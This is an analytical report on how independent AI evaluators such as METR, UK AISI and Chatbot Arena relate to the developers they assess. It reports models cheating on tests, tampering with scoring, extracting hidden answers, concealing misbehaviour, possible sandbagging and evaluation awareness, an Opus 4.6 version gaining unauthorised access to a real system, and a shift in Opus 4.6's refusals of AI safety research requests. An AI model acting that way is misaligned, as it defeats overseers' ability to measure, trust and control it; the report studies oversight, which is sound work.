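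Arena's defence of the difference between the two identical copies' scores was weaker. It said their margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it enters several variants and keeps the best score.

Arena also stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because the company could use the private scores to decide which model to release.

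A better argument was that the inflation fades as new people vote. Suppose a variant's first 1,000 votes inflate its score by 15 points. If Arena combines them with 2,000 new votes, about 5 points of inflation remain. With 9,000 new votes, only 1.5 points remain. The bias is worst at launch, when a new model is likely to get the most attention.

### The rules since then

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, adopts only one of them in full:

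| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No: companies see the scores privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading models |
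| List all retired models | Yes |

Arena also now labels a score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. It publishes its ranking code and some of its data, and says it adjusts the scores so that showing some models more often doesn't bias them. These improvements should eventually remove most of the inflation, but the public still can't see how many variants a company tried or how badly the others did.

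Arena has become a large business. According to The Next Web (2026), it became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations that September. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

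In the same announcement, Arena described itself as taking on the role of a neutral third party, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena has also started ranking models on alignment, including whether they falsely report that they have finished a task. OpenAI, which is an Arena customer, had several models among the top places in the first results. That isn't evidence of favouritism, but Arena now has to persuade readers that the customer relationship doesn't affect its rankings.

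### Money and access

In early 2025, someone who checked only ownership and funding would probably have trusted Chatbot Arena more than FrontierMath. Arena began at a university and let the public do the judging. Epoch, which made FrontierMath, had taken money from a company it ranked and given that company the answers. Yet Epoch contradicted its funder's headline score, and Arena's rules favoured companies that entered many variants. A check of organisational separation would have revealed the problem at Arena only if it covered access terms and the person checking knew that companies could discard scores.

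The FrontierMath case is only weak evidence that funding from a developer does no harm. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so the unconscious bias that affects financial auditors can have little effect on the result. An evaluator who has to decide whether a developer's safety argument is convincing could favour the developer much more easily.

Arena's rule resembles the old system in Gujarat, where a factory could choose a lenient auditor. On Arena, a company could keep the same evaluator and choose among its own models. OpenAI could have done something similar with FrontierMath, since it had the problems and could try many settings before announcing a score. Adamczewski and Bloom leave less room for this by giving every system the same fixed problems and the same budget. They write that AI's recent solutions to open problems "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities".

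Epoch AI and Arena have since moved in opposite directions on independence from AI companies. Epoch lists a $22.7 million donation in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has promised to keep ownership of its new benchmarks. Arena earns money from companies it ranks and still lets them withdraw model variants that score badly.

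## Testing before release: outside evaluators with limited time and access

METR, which studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, is stricter than Arena about who funds it. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its money comes from other donations, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models for its evaluations and research.

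METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, chief executive Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and kept such gifts below half of its funding. Barnes listed these donations and the free model access as examples of conflicting incentives.

METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and OpenAI's terms have given OpenAI a good deal of control over what METR may publish. Someone who checked only ownership and funding would miss these limits and would now rate METR as highly independent.

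### What METR's independence notes disclose

METR published reports on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with almost identical notes on independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not try to change conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusion or soften its tone because of OpenAI's review.

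OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer remove only sensitive details, which would give OpenAI much less power over an evaluator's conclusions.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company checks outside evaluators' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. This gives it more room to object than the review METR describes, because a developer that dislikes a finding may sincerely believe it is inaccurate. OpenAI also says that it offers to pay all its outside evaluators, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

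The same post quotes from some of OpenAI's contracts. One extract requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. It also treats outputs from unreleased models, or unreleased versions of a model, as confidential, so results from an early version could stay secret even after OpenAI launches the finished model. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so METR's terms may differ.

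### Testing time in early 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered both staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

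When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards.

METR's experience that spring fits the report fairly well. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February, and its work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini lasted 15 days. But the number of days is a crude measure of rigour, because AI agents can attempt dozens of test tasks at once without much supervision, while people need much longer to read what the agents did and work out whether a success was genuine.

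### What METR received for three OpenAI models

METR mainly measures an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task the agent completes half the time. The length of a task is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person.

OpenAI gave METR more to work with each time:

| | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
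|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days | About two weeks | Not stated |
| Versions tested | Earlier than the released one | Early and final | Final, and a "railfree" one |
| Reasoning traces | Apparently none | Yes, for a sample of runs | Yes |
| Background from OpenAI | Some internal test results | Answers to a checklist, some confidential | Answers to a questionnaire, incident reports, other test scores |
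| Time horizon | About 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes | No reliable figure |

(Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. "Railfree" presumably means without some of the usual safeguards.)

METR caught OpenAI's o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model. In one task, which was to make a calculation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but acknowledged that the model's outputs might not reveal it. METR did not think the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. It added that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a model after training.

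**GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.** METR's report includes a log of its access:

- 4 November: METR receives an early version.
- 5 November: it gets access to that version's reasoning traces, and sends OpenAI a checklist of questions.
- 7 November: it receives a newer version.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most important questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI says the 7 November version is final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results from this version, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
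- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a draft report.

METR collected its main results after the bug warning, which left about two days before it sent the draft, although it may have added more results later. It examined reasoning traces from 81 runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, but called its evidence weak. This may be partly because OpenAI did not promise to delete what METR sent to the version with visible reasoning. An evaluator with secret test tasks has good reason not to use them there.

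METR also accepted five groups of assumptions on OpenAI's word, without verifying them. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model in a way that would push it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

Relying on several assurances can leave more doubt than it seems to. If five assurances each have a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is only a 77% chance that all five are true. A false one would not necessarily overturn METR's conclusion, but an outsider would struggle to know which ones mattered most.

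METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It also thought that, unless progress broke sharply from its trend, OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or keep themselves running outside human control over the next six months. METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse. It left out most of the risk that the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, because assessing that convincingly might require much closer collaboration with the company.

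**GPT-5.6 Sol.** This time METR had the final version, its reasoning traces and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. But the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
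|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

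The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed and told METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, since a monitoring system that catches clumsy deception may miss careful deception. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

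### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it has no commercial reason to please AI companies. In April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tested a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer requests about cyberattacks.

AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once it had access to them. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI cautioned that its simulations lacked many of the defences of real networks. It also noted that the model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI tried, so its full ability may be greater.

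OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5 with safeguards to prevent people from using it for serious attacks. AISI's experts found a serious weakness in these safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI then made several changes. However, the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI responds that other outside experts also tested the safeguards, and that the final version blocked every serious bypass they found and OpenAI verified. But this claim covers only the bypasses from those tests, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone retried AISI's method on the final version. It says it remains committed to working with AISI.

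Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough, and that companies had no obligation to listen to evaluators. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might work, and that OpenAI could still catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

OpenAI changed the safeguards because of AISI's challenge. But a developer can act on a report without fixing the flaw. JPMorgan's model reviewers asked for repairs, then approved the model without seeing them. AISI was in a weaker position than those reviewers, because OpenAI did not need its approval.

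Other evaluators had a milder version of this problem. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released one and planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

UK AISI does not seem to have become less candid to protect its access. In September 2026 it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's problem with GPT-5.5 was that it lacked a working copy of what it needed to test.

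### Control of the design and control of the infrastructure

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control an evaluator may have. Control of the design means deciding what to test, which harms count and how to score the results. Control of the infrastructure covers the computers, data, funding and access to models that the tests require. They looked for evidence of both in 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 sources.

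Three researchers independently coded each project from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They rated independence as none, minimal, partial or high:

| Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Kenya's part in an international test of several languages | None |
| Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Two medical studies | Not assessed |
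| Shared | Outside Africa | Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African-led | Outside Africa | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three language benchmarks | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African-led | Lelapa AI's language model tests | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's language study | High |
| African-led | None used | Two reviews of other people's evaluations or research | Limited to the analysis |

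No project that controlled only its design was rated more than partially independent, largely because of how Adan and colleagues defined the ratings. They defined partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team that controlled only the design could hardly have been rated higher. They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence.

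The project details are more informative than the ratings. The Uhura team tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, and several team members worked at OpenAI. The team published independently, but OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing access. SAfriSenti's researchers had no outside funding, but they could use university computers and paid cloud services because they were adapting existing language models. An evaluator can therefore sometimes control its infrastructure cheaply. More computers would not have given them access to an unreleased commercial model, and none of the 12 projects recorded having such access.

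The researchers also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Neither Canada's institute nor Kenya's has a record of running a model, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain why some institutes have no such record. The missing records don't prove that the two institutes ran no models, and the documents don't show whether they wanted to.

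In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise mistakes in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring tools, which may have made errors harder to correct.

Britain's AISI helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each, so it had as much control as any participant. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, but the institute had to depend on OpenAI for a working version of GPT-5.5. An evaluator's independence can therefore change from one model to the next, even if its staff, budget and legal status stay the same.

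### Is poor access a failure of structure or of substance?

This was a failure of structure, judged by what would have fixed it, because the arrangement between OpenAI and AISI made the testing less thorough. A more skilled evaluator in AISI's place in April 2026 would have received the same misconfigured version of GPT-5.5. AISI's existing staff could have tested a working version if OpenAI had supplied one and waited for the results.

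A check of ownership and funding would have missed this problem, and reading the contract might not have helped either. A developer can promise generous access, but a late bug warning or a faulty configuration can still undermine it. A structure test should therefore cover what the evaluator received, and when, as well as what the developer promised. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes such a check possible.

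The Frontier Model Forum gives some reasons why developers limit access. Repeating a developer's tests can take a lot of time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. It also requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Forum says are often difficult to provide. These difficulties are real, but the developer decides whether they justify limiting access, and it has an interest in an early launch.

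METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to o3, but its measurement was less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in METR's tasks. Tasks that were harder to cheat on might have produced a usable figure with the same access, so this was mainly a failure of substance. It also shows that an evaluator can fall behind even as its access improves, because the models are improving too.

Outside evaluators with very little control can still be useful. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible so that it could estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead.

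The reviewers controlled neither the design nor the infrastructure, but OpenAI says it changed its process because of their advice. It also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. That record is good evidence that the reviewers had influence, but it doesn't show whether they would have found something else if they could have run their own experiments.

### Why admitting limits is a sign of rigour

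METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and said that it trusted none of them. Its usual method gave 11.3 hours, and the other two estimates were much larger. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have seen a precise and plausible number. Publishing all three made its work look less impressive but gave readers a more accurate idea of what it knew. An evaluator that wants to know the answer has to notice when its test has failed, so a statement like this is evidence of both skill and candour.

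Evaluators' admissions about the limits of their work are much more useful when they are specific. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their findings on OpenAI's o1 model as preliminary and a "partial assessment". That was honest, but almost any evaluator could say the same about any model. In its caveats about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR specified which version had a possible bug, how many reasoning traces it had examined and which of OpenAI's statements it had not verified. OpenAI could have disputed most of these details if they were wrong.

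Caveats can help an evaluator avoid blame, since one that hedges everything can never be wrong. METR has partly addressed this problem by making predictions. In November 2025 it estimated that, if trends held, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would be at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and it used 20 hours as a more cautious limit. In June, the usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, below both limits. However, the confidence interval reaches 40 hours and METR does not trust the figure, so it is hard to say whether the prediction was right.

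Admitting a limit also does not remove it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its work with AI companies as informal pilots and called for evaluators to have formal commitments on access. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it still did not regard its work for OpenAI as formal oversight in June 2026.

"Could not verify" provides no evidence either way, so it should not be read as mild approval. In the earlier illustration, a clean report from a skilled and candid evaluator cut the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 8%, but a report that the evaluator could not run the test would leave it at 30%. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 was good evidence that the original safeguards were weak, but it gave the public almost no information about whether the final ones worked.

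## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR measured what OpenAI's models could do, but with Anthropic it has more often reviewed the company's risk reports, which argue that its models are safe enough, and pointed out weaknesses in the argument. METR published four of these reviews between October 2025 and October 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low, but it became less and less satisfied with the evidence.

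### A corrected answer in the pilot review

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic gave METR a complete draft of the risk report on 20 August 2025. It also shared a review by its own staff, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff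 privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's most productive question was about reasoning traces. A developer can read these for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

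METR still had objections to the revised version. It thought Opus 4 could be misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) in ways so simple that the model wouldn't need to write down any reasoning. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which might let it behave well only during tests. But METR considered Opus 4 too limited to pose much risk, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

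Anthropic redacted a few details of its training methods and research from the public version, and METR thought this was reasonable. Two of these details affected METR's own judgement: an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not directly verify the estimate. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared both details with METR.

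### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic sent METR a draft risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, made two main objections.

METR again raised concerns about evaluation awareness. It expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not looked closely at how that affected the model's behaviour. METR also pointed to signs of misconduct that Anthropic's tests had missed. It found 19 cases of Opus 4.6 cheating on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not tested the two in quite the same way.

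The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about what Opus 4.6 could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers only after the company followed up with them.

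Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one, but said the redactions had little influence on its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

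That reason later looked weaker. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed some that an earlier search for incidents had missed. They contained an incident from January in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Preparing for outside review had therefore helped uncover an incident before METR read any of the transcripts. The incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents may only mean that nobody has searched well enough. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025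 to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

METR returned to the employee survey in its next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. This time Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from monitoring its own rate of progress. METR's review describes several more problems.

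The lowest-risk answer to the crucial question was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected. METR's earlier trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own productivity.

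METR also disagreed with one part of Anthropic's argument, that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR found that the report did not contain enough evidence to support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but largely because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

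### Why the May review has two versions

While answering METR's questions, Anthropic revealed that one of the five employees, whom it had counted as a "no", had never directly answered the crucial question. The correct result after follow-up was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR's March review had stated that all five changed their answers, so METR corrected its own account as well as Anthropic's when it looked at the survey again.

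METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covered the risk report as it then stood. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, and left out the criticisms they would resolve. Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools that employees were asked to imagine in the survey. METR published both versions and recommended the original.

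The March review also has two versions, but in that case Anthropic had already sent METR a revised report. METR (2026) explains the differences in an appendix. Publishing both is good practice, because a reader who sees only the final review can't tell a report that needed many corrections from one that needed none.

| Review | Significant issues before revision | After | Minor issues before revision | After |
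|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

(METR gave the totals for 2025, and some of the issues remaining that October were new. The other figures come from counting the issues in its documents.)

METR reported no "critical" issues in these three reviews. This offers limited reassurance, because METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to change the main conclusion, so it will report few or none when it agrees with that conclusion.

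Most of the changes improved Anthropic's wording or argument. In March, for example, METR dropped a complaint that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a source of misalignment. The correction about reasoning traces was more important because it concerned what Anthropic had done to the model.

### The October 2026 verdict

Anthropic's next risk report covered the period up to 15 July 2026. It raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and more evaluation awareness, than the company believed. METR had pressed Anthropic on both subjects, though Anthropic may have included them for its own reasons.

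Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

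Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

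This verdict is consistent. Someone might reasonably guess that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, and still think the engineer's calculations are poor. But that guess doesn't help in deciding whether to let lorries across. AI models are getting more capable, so a similar guess about current models won't help in judging later ones.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already raised some doubt about the limits on the models' abilities. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

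### Was METR independent of Anthropic?

METR does well on the financial part of a structure test, since it takes no money from AI companies, but badly on selection and access. Anthropic chose METR, decided what it could see and could have blocked at least three of the four reviews. METR had permission to say publicly that it was working on the March and May reviews, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared, though they wouldn't have known what was in it.

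Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw, Gyges argues. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

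People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join METR. His post harshly criticises AI companies, including Anthropic, so his move hardly suggests that METR is becoming more lenient. But if he reviewed safety work he had helped to do at Anthropic, he would be assessing his own work, which the rules for financial auditors forbid.

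METR does much better when judged on the substance of its reviews. It quoted the sentences it disputed and explained its objections, so Anthropic could try to prove it wrong. It also found errors that Anthropic's own staff had missed. The October 2026 review is the weakest of the four on effort because it relied on a single document from Anthropic.

Effective challenge also requires influence, and METR's is harder to assess. The changes it documented were mainly to Anthropic's reports. In its first three reviews, METR mentions no case of Anthropic delaying or restricting a model because of METR's objections. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR finished reviewing it.

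### Is the criticism cheap?

A sceptic could say that pages of criticism do Anthropic little harm as long as each review ends by agreeing that the risk is low, because most people will remember only the conclusion and the criticism makes it more believable.

The four reviews can't settle this, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one would both have agreed with Anthropic if the risk was low. They would differ only if it was high. Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, and the reviewer always agrees with Anthropic when it is low. If the reviewer would also agree in 20% of cases where the risk was high, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence to about 98%. If it would agree in 90% of those cases, the reader's confidence should rise to about 91%.

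In 2025 METR found Anthropic's evidence adequate, but by May 2026 it found that the evidence did not support the company's conclusion. It has also suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. These are substantive criticisms, but a reviewer anxious to keep its access might make them too, challenging the reasoning without disputing the conclusion.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these explanations apart:

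- METR rejects one of Anthropic's main conclusions, and the public can see whether it keeps its access.
- Anthropic does something costly because of a review, such as delaying a release or following METR's March advice to monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code.
- A reviewer that Anthropic did not choose reads the same private material and reaches its own conclusion.
- METR states before a review begins which findings would make it disagree.

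The last would be the easiest to arrange. METR came close to this in May, when it said it would probably have classed some issues as critical if there had been no outside evidence about Opus 4.6. But it said this only after reaching its verdict.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR generated facts when it measured the time horizons of OpenAI's models, and it analysed evidence when it judged whether Anthropic's facts supported its conclusions. Shlegeris thinks these jobs take different skills and the same organisation need not do both. He suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest.

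That would leave analysts heavily dependent on the developer. They can reason well and still be wrong if the developer's facts are wrong. Persistent questions sometimes reveal a mistake, as happened with the reasoning traces, but METR could not check the estimate of computation directly.

Shlegeris also distinguishes conclusions based on facts the evaluator has published from those based on facts it has kept private. He calls the second kind "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and plans to find a better name. The term doesn't cover conclusions based on published facts that readers can't check, because readers can still see how those facts support the conclusion.

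METR's reviews let readers assess some of its judgements but not others. Readers can't check that one employee failed to answer the survey question, but they can decide for themselves how much it matters. In March, by contrast, METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had. It dropped the criticism after Anthropic privately gave it some information about the cause. METR didn't publish the explanation, so readers have to trust that it was a good one.

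The two distinctions give four combinations, with examples from Shlegeris's own classification:

| | Conclusion rests on published facts | Conclusion rests on the developer's private facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Generates facts** | The US government's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Security tests in which outsiders try to break into a company's systems |
| **Analyses evidence** | Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' reasoning | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report |

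### When readers cannot see the evidence

Anthropic defends the use of private evidence by arguing that some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field isn't ready for this. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She thinks it will be impossible to develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

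The disagreement became more pressing in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access than for the October review and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, the study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

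METR's judgement in November 2026 may well have been better informed than in 2025, when its access was narrower. But in 2025 readers could follow most of Anthropic's argument and decide whether METR's objections were good. This time they could not see the most important evidence, so they had to rely on METR's structure and record because they could no longer judge the rigour of its analysis.

Organisational separation matters more in this situation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which leaves room for the unconscious bias seen in the experiments on financial auditors. A reviewer that could survive losing its access would be easier to trust. According to Shlegeris, Redwood is roughly in that position, since losing its official relationships with developers would set it back but not threaten its existence.

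METR found mistakes in Anthropic's reports and published them, which counts in its favour. But it did so while agreeing that the risk was low. As with Gujarat's audit firms, good work under one set of incentives may not continue under another.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat evidence that a developer withholds. Shlegeris points out that if they make their best guess, a company with bad news does better by hiding it. But assuming the worst makes their ratings less accurate, and companies can then dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, once marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

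One way round this is to publish both a best guess about the risk and a judgement on whether the developer's evidence supports its claim. METR did so in May and October 2026. A reader who distrusts METR's ties to Anthropic can disregard its guess that the risk was low and still use its finding that Anthropic had not shown it to be low.

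## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator has access like an employee's, which for Charnock and colleagues means roughly what the developer's own risk assessors can use, including live systems, internal documents and conversations with staff. Evaluators who tested models before release had lacked much of this access, so embedding should help them find more. It also brings them closer to the people whose work they judge, which is a warning sign under a structure test.

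### Resident inspectors in other industries

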